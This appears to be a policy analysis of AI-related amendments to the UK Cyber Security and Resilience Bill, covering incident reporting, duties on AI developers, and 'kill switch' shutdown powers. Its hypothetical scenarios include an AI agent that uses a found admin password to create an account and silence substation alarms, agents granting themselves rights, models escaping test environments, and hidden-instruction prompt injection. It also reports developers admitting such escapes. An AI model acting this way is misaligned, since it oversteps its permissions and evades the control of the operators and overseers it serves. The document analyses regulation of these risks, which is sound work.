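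| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | The full report must give details of any such systems and their part in the incident | The same three groups, and data centres |
| 9 | The NCSC must share "relevant technical information" with the AI Security Institute within 72 hours | Incidents that materially involve such systems |

The systems were "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". The new factor would have counted even if someone had "mitigated or prevented" the potential impact.

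Iqbal Mohamed tabled the text, which closely follows a draft in PauseAI UK's evidence of January 2026. Ben Spencer moved it without endorsing it and told the committee that he had not discussed the amendments' precise purpose with Mohamed. He later withdrew the lead amendment.

MPs improved on PauseAI UK's draft in two places. The draft would have rewritten the test for data centres to match the one for other operators, deleting the words "could have had" and so removing the only near-miss reporting in the Bill. The tabled version kept that test unchanged. Under the draft, the NCSC's duty would also have had no effect until a minister designated a body to receive the information, while amendment 9 named the Institute directly.

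The most important amendment, Amendment 1, has a drafting problem that nobody raised in the debate. It adds a factor to a list that an operator consults only to decide whether the impact is significant. The rail company could accept that its failure was entirely new and still conclude that the impact was insignificant, because six late inspections had hurt no one. The words "mitigated or prevented" support the opposite conclusion, but they are part of a test of actual or likely impact. A drafter who wants reports of new failures should make novelty a separate ground for reporting, so that the operator does not have to weigh it against the number of users.

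### The minister's reply

Narayan objected that naming AI would put one source of risk ahead of the rest. That is a reasonable answer to amendments 1, 5 and 7, which would have made some incidents reportable because of their cause, but a poor answer to amendments 2, 4, 6 and 8, which would only have added a line to a report the organisation already had to write. The Bill already requires that report to identify one kind of cause, an incident at another regulated organisation.

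He could have offered a neutral version that required the full report to identify "the systems that caused or contributed to the incident, and how", which would cover both AI agents and faulty routers. Regulators may be able to ask for this anyway, because they decide the form of each notification. But twelve regulators might each ask for it differently, which would make the answers hard to combine.

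Narayan also cited the AI Security Institute as evidence that the government was dealing with AI risks. That was an odd reason to resist amendment 9, which would have given the Institute more information.

He had little need to answer the case for the amendments, because the committee barely heard it. Spencer spoke mostly about bots, deepfakes and criminals who use language models to probe systems, while PauseAI UK was mainly concerned with AI that fails inside an essential service, whether or not an attacker causes the failure.

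Five days later, Narayan told the committee that data centres would have to report near misses because the economy depends so heavily on data centres. By 12 October, Narayan was considering how the regime could identify near misses involving AI and how organisations could share lessons from AI incidents. According to Telecompaper, the amendment that followed a week later is meant to help the government learn how these incidents occur.

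### How would an operator know that a failure is new?

Under the February wording, the failure has to be new to "the relevant sector", but a water company knows little about what has gone wrong in other companies' control rooms, particularly if those companies had no duty to report it.

PauseAI UK anticipated this. It wanted operators to judge novelty from the information they had and to report if in doubt, and it expected regulators to keep and share a register of known failures. The amendments included none of this, so an operator facing a large fine would have had to hope that the regulator interpreted them as PauseAI UK did. The register would also start empty, and the Bill would make it hard to fill with useful detail, because warnings to other organisations cannot include confidential information or anything that might harm a regulated organisation's security or commercial interests.

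It is also unclear how different a failure has to be to count as new. For example, an attacker could get a company's AI assistant to obey an instruction hidden in an email or in a calendar invitation. If these are two different failure modes, nearly every incident is new. If all hidden instructions count as one failure mode, the sector had its first case some time ago, and the factor no longer applies to any of them.

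A more basic problem with the novelty test is that the amendments were meant to find patterns, which requires reports of repeated failures. Once one rail company had reported the false inspections, the same failure at a second company would no longer be new to the sector. The regulator would know that the failure could happen but not how often it had. It would be better to ask companies to report any failure in which an AI system acted outside its instructions or permissions, and let the regulator decide which ones are new.

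### Too many reports or too few

Industry witnesses worried that clause 15 was already too wide. Sanjana Mehta of ISC2, a professional body for cyber-security specialists, told MPs that, without clear thresholds, organisations might over-report and burden the regulators. The trade association techUK argued that any phishing email is technically "capable of" having a significant impact on a company with weak defences. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*, a witness made the same objection to the word "likely" and asked instead for measurable thresholds, such as unauthorised and persistent access to a system.

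So far the regime has produced too few reports. Organisations reported 13 incidents under the NIS Regulations in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)*. Ten times the 2021 figure would be 220 reports a year, or fewer than one per working day across all twelve regulators. The Bill will cover many more organisations, and regulators are short of qualified staff, but they could handle some extra reports about AI.

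Each report also takes time when the organisation has least to spare. UK Finance, which represents banks, told the committee that many firms already report the same incident under several regimes. The Conservatives' new clause 7 would have required ministers to publish proposals for a single reporting channel within a year. Narayan was sympathetic but refused the deadline. The Labour MP Allison Gardner had relevant experience from working on a joint service for AI regulation in the NHS, which was still fixing problems after three years. Extra questions about AI would be easier to justify on one shared form than on four separate ones.

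Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, wanted to narrow the Bill instead. The UK Parliament's list of amendments for 21 August includes her proposal to replace "capable of having" an adverse effect with "likely to have" one in the definition of an incident. She also proposed deleting "could have had" from the test for data centres. Her explanatory statement says the first change would make the definition consistent with the likelihood tests later in the Bill.

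For most operators, that change would make little difference to what they report. They have to report only incidents that have already affected their systems and have, or are likely to have, a significant impact. A phishing email that staff delete meets neither condition, and in its objection techUK confuses the wide definition with this narrower test. The changes would affect data centres much more, because they would no longer have to report near misses.

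"Likely" is also hard to apply to AI. A security team can estimate what a ransomware gang will do next because it has seen hundreds of such gangs. If an AI agent gives itself administrator rights for the first time, the team knows that the agent is capable of serious harm but has almost nothing to base a probability on. An operator could therefore honestly but wrongly conclude that harm was not likely.

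### Near misses

The Bill's wider test covers an intruder who is waiting to attack, because serious harm is likely if nobody acts, but it mostly doesn't cover an accident that someone has already stopped. For example, if an engineer stops an AI agent one command before it would have shut down a pumping station, the agent may have affected the security of the system, but the impact has not been significant and is no longer likely to be.

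Data centres are the exception, and their test may extend further than ministers intended. It covers incidents that could have had a significant impact on the data centre's systems or service, or "any other impact" in the UK that is significant. Suppose an AI developer trains models in its own data centre, and a model gets out of its test environment and nearly disrupts a bank, while the data centre itself runs normally. Read literally, "any other impact" could still require the developer to report this, provided it counts as an incident. The developer would reply that the duty applies to it only as a provider of data centre services, and a regulator would need clearer wording to be confident of winning. According to the notes by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, regulations may later list factors for data centres, which could settle the point.

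For other operators, a duty to report near misses would work better if it were separate from the duty to report serious incidents. Near misses don't need to be reported within 24 hours, and a company may be reluctant to tell a regulator that can fine it about an embarrassing mistake. A lighter duty could give operators 30 days, apply only where an AI system can change the systems behind an essential service, and bar the regulator from using the report as grounds for a fine. The last condition is the hardest to accept, because some near misses result from negligence, but without it the regulator would probably receive very few reports. The October clause on AI agents could lead to regulations that impose this kind of notification duty.

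### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an electricity company distributes power to 600,000 homes and pays a managed service provider to run an AI agent on its network. At 9 am on Monday, an employee asks the agent to clear a backlog of repeated alerts. The agent finds an administrator password in an old file, uses it to create a new account, and switches off the alarms at 40 substations. At 2 pm an engineer notices unusually few alarms on the screen, finds the new account and disables it. The alarms are working again by 3.30 pm, and no home has lost power.

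| Time since discovery | Under the Bill | With the February amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Monday, 2 pm) | The company finds no disruption, no affected users and no compromised data, so it probably has nothing to report | The company must also consider whether this failure is new to the energy sector |
| 24 hours (Tuesday, 2 pm) | Nothing due | First notice due, if the company decides that novelty makes the incident significant |
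| 72 hours (Thursday, 2 pm) | Nothing due | Full report due, with details of the agent and what it did |
| 96 hours (Friday, 2 pm) | Nothing due | Last moment for the NCSC to inform the AI Security Institute, if the first notice arrived at its deadline and mentioned the agent |
| 144 hours (Sunday, 2 pm) | Nothing due | Last moment for the NCSC if only the full report mentioned the agent |

The last two rows assume that the NCSC's 72 hours run from when it learns that AI was involved. Amendment 9 did not specify this.

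The provider has to decide for itself whether to report, and it may have to report even if the company does not. The factors it has to weigh include the effect on its users' systems, and its agent switched off a customer's alarms. If the company phones the provider at 4 pm on Monday, and the provider recognises at once that the incident is reportable, its deadlines are 4 pm on Tuesday and 4 pm on Thursday.

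The provider would then have to notify any customers the incident had probably harmed. The electricity company already knows. The provider's 60 other clients run the same agent, perhaps with old passwords in their own files, but the incident has not harmed them, so clause 16 does not require the provider to tell them. The Information Commission or the NCSC could warn any of these clients that are regulated, if it thought a warning necessary to prevent similar incidents. The February amendments would not have changed this.

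Suppose a fault develops at one of the silent substations at noon, and 12,000 homes lose power for three hours longer than they would have with working alarms. The company probably has to report this under the Bill, depending on the threshold for its sector. Its full report must describe the nature of the incident, but the company could truthfully write that an unauthorised account had disabled the alarms, and a regulator reading that would look for a hacker. Amendment 2 would have required the company to mention the agent. This is where the February proposals would have been most useful for the least burden.

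### How often ministers must review the law

Clause 40 requires the Secretary of State to report on how the legislation is working at least once every five years. PauseAI UK wanted a report at least every two years. It cited an AI Security Institute estimate that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would be about eight times as long after two years and about 180 times as long after five.

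In committee, Narayan defended the five-year interval against the Conservatives' proposal for a review after one year. He said that organisations would still be adjusting to the new rules and the picture would be incomplete. That is less of a problem after two years. However, the new duties will start in stages, so a report two years after the Act passes might have only a few months of incidents to examine. Counting the two years from the day the reporting duties take effect would make more sense.

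Peers returned to the question in September. Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Holmes proposed three years, and Arbuthnot separately proposed two, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments. Arbuthnot and Clement-Jones also wanted the reports to assess risks from outside the regime, which would include risks from AI developers that supply essential services but have no duties themselves.

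PauseAI UK also proposed an extra report whenever AI capabilities advanced enough to justify one. Ministers would have had a year to publish criteria for such an advance, and another year to report once the Institute or the Secretary of State decided that AI had met them. An advance in the Act's first year might therefore not have led to a report until the end of the second, when the ordinary two-year report would have been due.

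Annual figures would be quicker. Clause 15 already requires regulators to send the regime's central contact point, by 1 July each year, the number and nature of the incidents reported to them. Ministers could publish those totals with a separate count for AI if organisations stated in their incident reports whether AI was involved.

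## Whether to place duties on AI developers

An AI developer has duties under the Bill only if it does something besides train models, such as run a large data centre or supply a service so important that a regulator designates it. In the Lords Grand Committee, which sat on 1 and 3 September 2026, several peers wanted duties that would apply to developers because of the models they make. Baroness Lloyd of Effra opposed this for the government, partly because the AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests models before release. By the end of that month, the White House had asked two of the largest developers to stop giving AISI early access to their models.

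### What the amendments would have required

The list of amendments that UK Parliament published on 26 August contains five proposals that bear directly on developers.

| Proposal | Peers | What a developer would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Add "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services | Kidron, Clement-Jones | Secure the systems behind its service, report incidents and notify customers |
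| Give AISI's guidance legal weight | Tarassenko | Take account of the guidance if its digital service relies on AI |
| Set "red lines" for AI products | Kidron, Clement-Jones, Harding | Prove that its product cannot do certain things, and get AISI's approval before offering it in the UK |
| Let AISI set standards, inspect and enforce | Clement-Jones | Meet the standards, admit inspectors, and restrict or suspend a system if ordered |
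| Create a register of software providers | Birt, Londesborough, Clement-Jones | Certify its products as safe "when used as directed", and disclose new vulnerabilities within 24 hours |

The simplest proposal was Baroness Kidron's addition to the list of digital services. By 26 August she had widened her question about language models and chatbots to cover all generative AI models, including agents. A developer on the list would have to manage risks to the systems it relies on to provide its service. Those risks include theft of the model and tampering with its training data. They would not obviously include a customer using the model to attack a hospital, because the developer does not rely on the hospital's systems.

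Lloyd proposed a government amendment under which digital service providers would consider harm to any data relating to the service, not only users' data, when deciding whether to report an incident. This would have made Kidron's amendment more useful, because a regulated developer would then have to take the theft of its model into account even if no customer lost anything.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, wanted digital service providers to follow AISI's guidance when they rely on AI. This would affect companies that build on someone else's model as much as the company that trained it. His text also mistakenly refers to duties under "paragraph (1) of the NIS Regulations" without identifying which regulation, though many of them have a paragraph (1).

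The red lines clause was much more ambitious. It lists abilities that an AI product must not have, including evading human oversight or shutdown, copying itself in ways that endanger data, and independently carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. It also lists helping with weapons of mass destruction, helping terrorists, and deceiving people on a large scale. AISI would have to assess and approve each product before anyone could offer it in the UK. In her explanatory statement, Kidron calls these measures "not a ceiling but a floor".

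The clause has serious drafting problems. The first red line also forbids "resisting any action" that compromises data or services. The NIS Regulations define security as the ability to resist such actions, so on a literal reading the clause would ban an AI system for blocking an intruder. The drafters presumably meant to stop AI systems from resisting human control, and reused the Regulations' wording without noticing that it reversed the meaning.

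It is also unclear whether AISI should judge a model with or without its safeguards. AISI's test on a simulated company network, for example, measured what OpenAI's models could do with their safeguards disabled. If AISI judges models without safeguards, the clause might keep the most capable ones out of the UK, and defenders would lose them too. In his October statement, Narayan said that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments.

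Lord Clement-Jones's clause on AISI's powers is better designed, because it applies only to "frontier AI systems" that meet criteria set by ministers, such as the computing power used in training. But AISI could use the powers only where a system's capabilities pose a material risk to the systems behind essential activities. AISI might need to inspect a system to find out whether it poses that risk, so in practice it would depend on voluntary testing, published results or an incident to justify its first inspection. A drafter could fix this by letting AISI test any system that meets the criteria, and requiring a material risk only for orders to restrict or suspend it.

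Lord Birt's register would have covered providers of all software, including AI developers. A developer could hardly certify a language model as safe the way a manufacturer might certify a valve controller, because no known defence blocks every hidden instruction. The 24-hour rule is also risky, because if a developer had to tell every affected customer about a flaw before it had a fix, attackers would probably hear about it too.

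### The case for reaching the developer

The peers argued that an incident may be caused by a flaw in the model, which the organisation using the model cannot correct. A hospital's security duty therefore covers a risk that the hospital can limit but not remove.

Hospitals can't fix most of their other software either, and the Bill doesn't treat that as a reason to regulate the makers of operating systems. Birt's amendments at least treated AI and other software consistently. AI is somewhat different because even an expert with a copy of the model can't trace a fault through its code. So someone has to test the model extensively, and the developer is best placed to do that once for everybody.

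The peers' other argument was that many services may come to depend on a few suppliers. If 40 hospital trusts, two water companies and an energy firm all use the same model, one flaw affects all of them at once. No one could see the size of the problem from 43 separate risk assessments, and each regulator would see only part of it. This is a good reason to regulate a developer that has become a common point of failure, but not one whose models no essential service uses.

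### The government's reply

Lloyd replied that the regime exists to protect critical organisations. That describes the 2018 Regulations fairly well, but the Bill adds managed service providers and critical suppliers. By adding them, ministers had already accepted that customers sometimes can't manage a supplier's risks. They still had to explain why AI developers should be treated differently from other suppliers.

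She also argued that regulating developers would not stop hostile misuse, and there is evidence for this. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a British duty on OpenAI or Anthropic would at best delay attackers by a few months.

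A few months can still matter to an operator that needs time to replace old equipment. The National Cyber Security Centre has also found attackers using illegally resold access to commercial models, which the developers can detect and cut off. But the argument's bigger weakness is that it addresses misuse, while the peers were mainly worried about flaws in models that essential services use, which can cause harm even when nobody misuses them. By early September there were real examples of AI causing harm in this way. IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently admitted that their agents had escaped from test environments and breached other companies.

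### What voluntary testing has secured

Lloyd's remaining argument was that AISI already tests models before release. This testing is useful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Developers also give AISI access that customers don't get, such as models without their usual safeguards.

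However, AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. This mattered in September, when the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 25 September 2026). According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) pointed out that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

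The restriction lasted about two weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report of 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. The next day Narayan told MPs that ministers had been negotiating with the developers and the US government to keep AISI's access, including at a meeting of AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland. He said AISI was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

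Diplomacy therefore restored the access, but the UK had lost it because of a decision in Washington that no British law could have prevented. A legal duty to submit models would have changed the developers' choices without guaranteeing a test. Under such a duty, Anthropic could have refused the White House, broken British law, or kept the model out of the UK. The last option would have been the easiest, and it would have harmed British operators by denying them the model.

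Even with uninterrupted access to a model, AISI can tell the developer about a flaw but can't order a fix, and a hospital has no right to see the test results. The developer may also change the model after the test. A narrow duty could address these problems without a licensing system. Developers whose models exceed a set capability would have to tell AISI about a planned UK release, answer its questions about serious flaws, and warn regulated customers about any they had not fixed.

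Developers might also cooperate less with AISI if it had stronger powers. They currently show unreleased models to researchers who want to understand how the models work. They may be more guarded with inspectors who can suspend a product, particularly as AISI is part of government and not an independent regulator.

### Dependence on foreign models

The UK relies largely on American and Chinese models, so opponents of new duties fear that developers will delay releases or skip the British market. The UK also relies on foreign cloud services. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP told the Commons committee in February that at least 70% of government cloud procurement goes to three American companies.

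Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, instead concludes from the same facts that the public sector should buy British technology first, a policy that would benefit Civo. He told IT Pro that reliance on overseas suppliers gives foreign powers "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. The same article cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that competes with American providers, in which 74% of businesses said they worried about losing access to services. Neither source is neutral, but September's events support their point that access can depend on a foreign government's decision.

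Ministers have responded mainly by investing in hardware. In a Lords exchange on AI and national security recorded by Westminster Brief, the government described a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware that includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. The plan may give the UK something other countries need, but it will not give a hospital a British model to switch to if an American one becomes unavailable.

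Dependence on a developer is an argument for duties, because it increases the damage if the developer's model fails, but also an argument against them, because it makes the developer's threat to leave credible. How seriously to take that threat depends on how developers have responded to earlier rules.

### What the study of delayed releases measured

The usual evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that Smith cites against the October clause. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. They arrived at the figures of 11% for the EU and 7% for the UK.

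Euronews (2026) reports that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the dataset's 68 cases. The percentages work out to about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the 68 appear to combine the two. Even if the other 12 cases were all in the UK, regulation would still be the main cause of roughly half the UK's delays.

Figueiredo (2026) reports that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation caused most of the regulatory delays. The UK has kept its own version of that regulation. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays in the period they studied, but they warned that enforcing it could cause some later.

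The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that regulation can delay AI products, but little evidence on whether a cyber-security duty would. Data protection law governs how a developer collects training data and handles every user's conversations, whereas a duty to protect a model from theft would require something the developer has its own reasons to do. The red lines clause, by contrast, would certainly cause some delay, because a developer would have to wait for AISI's approval.

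Some of the study's limits matter here too:

- The researchers inferred causes from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame the law for a delay that also had commercial or technical reasons.
- The headline rates count a delay of a few weeks in the same way as a model that never arrived.
- Meta accounts for a disproportionate share, with 15% of its releases delayed or withheld in the UK and 26% in the EU.
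- The study leaves out Chinese developers, whose models British organisations also use.

GovAI also found that the UK had no delays in getting the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. This finding is more relevant than the 7% to defenders who want the best available model.

The dataset also gives an idea of how much work it would take to approve every product. These four companies alone averaged about 47 releases a year, and "an AI product or service" would also include products from thousands of other companies. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists.

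### Three forms of duty

Parliament could put duties on all large developers, limit them to developers that regulators designate as critical suppliers, or leave regulated customers to impose them by contract.

| | All large developers | Designated critical suppliers | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Every developer above a set size or capability | Developers on which regulated services depend | Developers whose customers insist |
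| What is still missing | A definition, and a regulator with enough staff | Regulations that say what designated suppliers must do | Standard terms, and bargaining power for small customers |
| Who acts against a company abroad | AISI or the Information Commission | The regulator that designated it | The customer, through a court or arbitrator |
| Main sanctions | A fine, or suspension of the product in the UK | A fine, once regulations provide for one | Damages, or the end of the contract |

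Only a duty on all large developers would apply before a model becomes important to an essential service. But it would also cover developers that pose little risk to such services, and ministers would have to keep changing the threshold for counting as large as training methods improve.

Designation is more precise, and Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer, wanted to make it more precise still. Under his proposal, regulators would have to assess whether a supplier's failure posed a systemic risk, and could not designate a supplier just because one operator used it. The developer of a general-purpose model with customers in several sectors would probably meet this test, but the maker of a diagnostic model for a single hospital would not, even if the hospital could not manage without it.

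Operators can impose duties on AI developers by contract without a new law. A large energy company can negotiate terms that suit its systems, but a small hospital trust usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. Regulators could publish minimum terms, or ministers could use regulations to require operators to obtain them. If every NHS trust had to insist on the same clause about disclosing flaws, a developer would find it harder to refuse.

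Suppose an outside researcher tells an American developer that a certain phrase makes its model reveal any document it has read. The 43 organisations in the earlier example use the model, but no attacker has used the phrase yet. If the developer were a digital service provider under Kidron's amendment, it would have to manage the risk but would probably have nothing to report, because the flaw has not affected its systems. If it were a critical supplier, it would have no reporting duty until ministers made regulations. Baroness Harding's proposed clause on near misses would have required both kinds of company to report a "cyber threat" within 72 hours, but her definition could cover almost any software flaw. If disclosure were left to contracts, the trusts with a disclosure clause would hear about the problem, and the others might not.

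Whichever form Parliament chose, the law would need to state expressly that developers must disclose serious flaws, because adding developers to an existing category would not be enough to require this.

### Enforcement against a company abroad

The Bill can apply to foreign companies, but a regulator still has to make them comply. A fine works best against a developer with an office, staff or bank accounts in the UK. Courts in other countries generally don't collect a foreign government's fines, so a company with nothing in the UK can ignore a fine if it is willing to give up British business. The duty on overseas cloud providers to nominate a UK representative gives the regulator someone to contact, but not necessarily any assets to collect a fine from.

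Contracts are easier to enforce across borders than regulators' fines. The UK, the US and China all belong to the New York Convention, under which their courts normally enforce the decisions of foreign arbitrators. A British energy firm with an arbitration clause may therefore recover money from a developer that a British regulator could not fine. The firm would first have to prove a breach, and the developer's terms may limit what it can claim.

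The government can avoid having to enforce rules abroad by regulating the vendor's customers. Its amendments 102 and 103, on UK Parliament's list of 4 September, would let the Secretary of State direct an organisation that carries on an essential activity, or supplies one, to stop using a vendor's products, or to remove or modify them, whether or not the vendor is established in the UK. The Secretary of State would have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate to a national security risk, and would normally consult the vendor first.

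This works against any supplier, but only by taking its product away from British users. It can't make a developer repair a model or explain a failure, and an ordinary safety flaw might not be a national security risk. In the same week, ministers were also considering whether they should be able to limit access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). If Smith is right, the October clause on AI agents will apply directly to foreign developers.

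Open models are the hardest case for all of these methods. If a water company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, its only contract with the developer may be a standard licence. The developer may have no presence in the UK and may not know the company exists. A British regulator can still require the water company to test the model, limit what the model can access and be able to operate without it.

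## Emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres

Fining a hospital for weak security won't stop an AI system that is disrupting it now. For emergencies, the Bill relies on the national security directions in Part 4. In June 2026 MPs from several parties proposed a more explicit power to shut down AI systems and whole data centres. Peers proposed it again in September, and the government refused.

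### What a national security direction can do

Clause 43 (in both the first print and the Lords print) lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated person to take particular steps when a threat to network and information systems puts national security at risk. The minister must consider the direction necessary and proportionate, and the maximum fine for disobeying it is the highest in the Bill.

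The clause doesn't mention AI, but an order to disconnect an AI system would be a fairly ordinary use of it. If a foreign intelligence service took over the model that an energy company uses to balance its network, a minister could order the company to disconnect the model, or order a data centre to cut power to the servers that run it.

A minister can issue a direction only if the threat is to national security. If an AI agent mistakenly deleted one hospital trust's waiting list, the incident would be serious, but a minister would struggle to justify a direction. A direction would be much easier to justify if the same agent did this at 40 trusts in a morning.

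It is less clear who can receive a direction. The government's August amendments, in UK Parliament's running list, describe the existing recipients as those ministers have specified in regulations under clause 29. If that is what "regulated person" means in Part 4, operators of essential services under the NIS Regulations don't automatically qualify, and ministers can't direct anyone until they have made the clause 29 regulations. The amendments would let ministers also specify anyone who carries on an essential activity in the UK or provides essential goods or services. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations first, but an urgent procedure would let ministers make them without waiting for approval.

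A minister could also use the vendor directions in the same amendments to have an AI system disabled. The direction must allow a reasonable period for each step, which might be only minutes if the system is switching off substations. The minister can cite national security grounds to skip consulting the vendor, and can forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists.

Secrecy makes the power hard to scrutinise. On 10 February the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that ministers had redacted for security reasons, and the minister said yes. Spencer evidently did not think this settled the matter, because he quoted the exchange in a point of order two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament. New clause 15, an unsuccessful Commons proposal about foreign threats, would have sent any information too sensitive to publish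 to the Intelligence and Security Committee. A drafter could sensibly do the same with secret directions.

Part 4 also doesn't require anyone to prepare for a direction. A data centre operator might receive a valid direction and not know which of its servers run the AI system.

### What new clause 12 would have added

Alex Sobel's new clause 12 was meant to fix this. It would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres make available. The clause used the word "may", so a government that disliked the idea could have left the powers unused.

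To order a shutdown, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there is a security or operational compromise of one or more relevant network and information systems;
- an AI system that a data centre makes available to essential services, or to many people in the UK, caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk".

The clause defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant loss of defence or intelligence capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

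This covers more than the word "catastrophic" suggests. If criminals used a chatbot to help write ransomware that disrupted hospitals across a region, the chatbot would have contributed to the compromise, and the disruption would be large. On a literal reading, the minister could then shut down the chatbot, even if millions of people used it and shutting it down would not unlock any patient records. The clause should also have required the minister to believe that the shutdown would reduce the harm.

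New clause 12 should also have required the minister to consider other users. Unlike Part 4, it has no express test of necessity or proportionality, and it doesn't require the minister to try switching off the AI system before closing the data centre. A court might well expect a minister to do so anyway, but it would be better to put the requirement in the text than to leave it to a hearing after the data centre has closed.

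If ministers had made the regulations, they would have had to place duties on data centres used to train or run AI systems. The clause's broad definition would have covered nearly all data centres. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure communication channel for the minister, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could have reopened only once they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

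The criminal offence is poorly targeted because it covers failure to meet these preparatory duties but not refusal to shut down. An operator that installed the switch, rehearsed using it and then ignored the minister's order might commit no offence under the clause, and ministers would need to provide a separate penalty in the regulations.

The regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister designates, close an operator's premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believe that the operator has committed the offence or may be about to. The clause does not require an emergency at the time. Read literally, it would let ministers give themselves the power to close a data centre because it had missed an exercise.

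The safeguards have a similar problem, because each power lacks one that the other has. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister must give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. The clause doesn't require a report when the minister closes premises because of a suspected offence. In that case the operator gets written notice and can apply to the High Court, which can cancel the requirements or award compensation. An operator that receives an ordinary shutdown order has no such right under the clause and would have to seek judicial review. A drafter should apply both parliamentary scrutiny and the right to apply to the High Court to both powers.

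Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown, but the proposal's text requires notice only of action the minister has already taken.

### Who supported it, and what happened

Eleven MPs had added their names to Sobel's by early June, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Seven were Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman.

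Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, backed the clause. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that the UK is not truly sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug", Computer Weekly reported. He said the clause would help the government intervene if someone used UK data centres for cyber-attacks, or if it had reason to believe that a company was developing superintelligent AI in the UK.

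The clause would have helped with the first of Miotti's cases but probably not the second, because a model still in development would not normally meet the trigger. The clause would also have required ministers to report every six months on threats that include "superintelligent AI", but a report alone would not have allowed them to shut down a data centre.

MPs debated Sobel's new clause 12 with many other amendments on 16 June. He argued that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them. His clause was not among the three amendments that MPs voted on, according to Valerie Vaz's record.

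Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a revised version for the Lords Grand Committee, which reached that part of the Bill by 3 September.

| | Part 4 direction | New clause 12 | Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the minister can order | Particular steps | Shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it makes available | Shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system "deployed on a substantial scale" |
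| Main test | Risk to national security | AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | The same, but the AI system need only operate from a data centre |
| Who must prepare | Nobody | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| Main sanction | Fine of up to £17 million or 10% of turnover | An offence with no stated sentence | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |

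The Lords version partly closes the gap for models that a developer is still testing. If such a model escaped from a data centre and caused a catastrophic compromise, the minister could shut down the whole data centre but not the model alone, because the power over individual AI systems covers only those deployed on a substantial scale. This is a flaw, since switching off one model would do far less damage.

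The prison sentence would also have had little effect, because data centre operators and AI providers are nearly always companies and the clause doesn't make their directors liable. The peers also added a subsection without updating the cross-references, so the duty to give notice refers to the subsection on sentences instead of the one on closing premises.

Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" that would stop a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to IT Pro, which cited the BBC. But his clause would have let the minister act only after some compromise had occurred.

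The Cabinet Office rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Nina Lloyd, Press Association, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). The reasoning, according to the BBC account summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use it, or build a similar one, elsewhere.

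### Would a shutdown work?

According to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo understood the government's decision and thought that one country could not operate a switch without the cooperation of AI providers and those who run the infrastructure behind them. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes a blunter version of the same objection, that systems built in the US would overwhelm Britain anyway.

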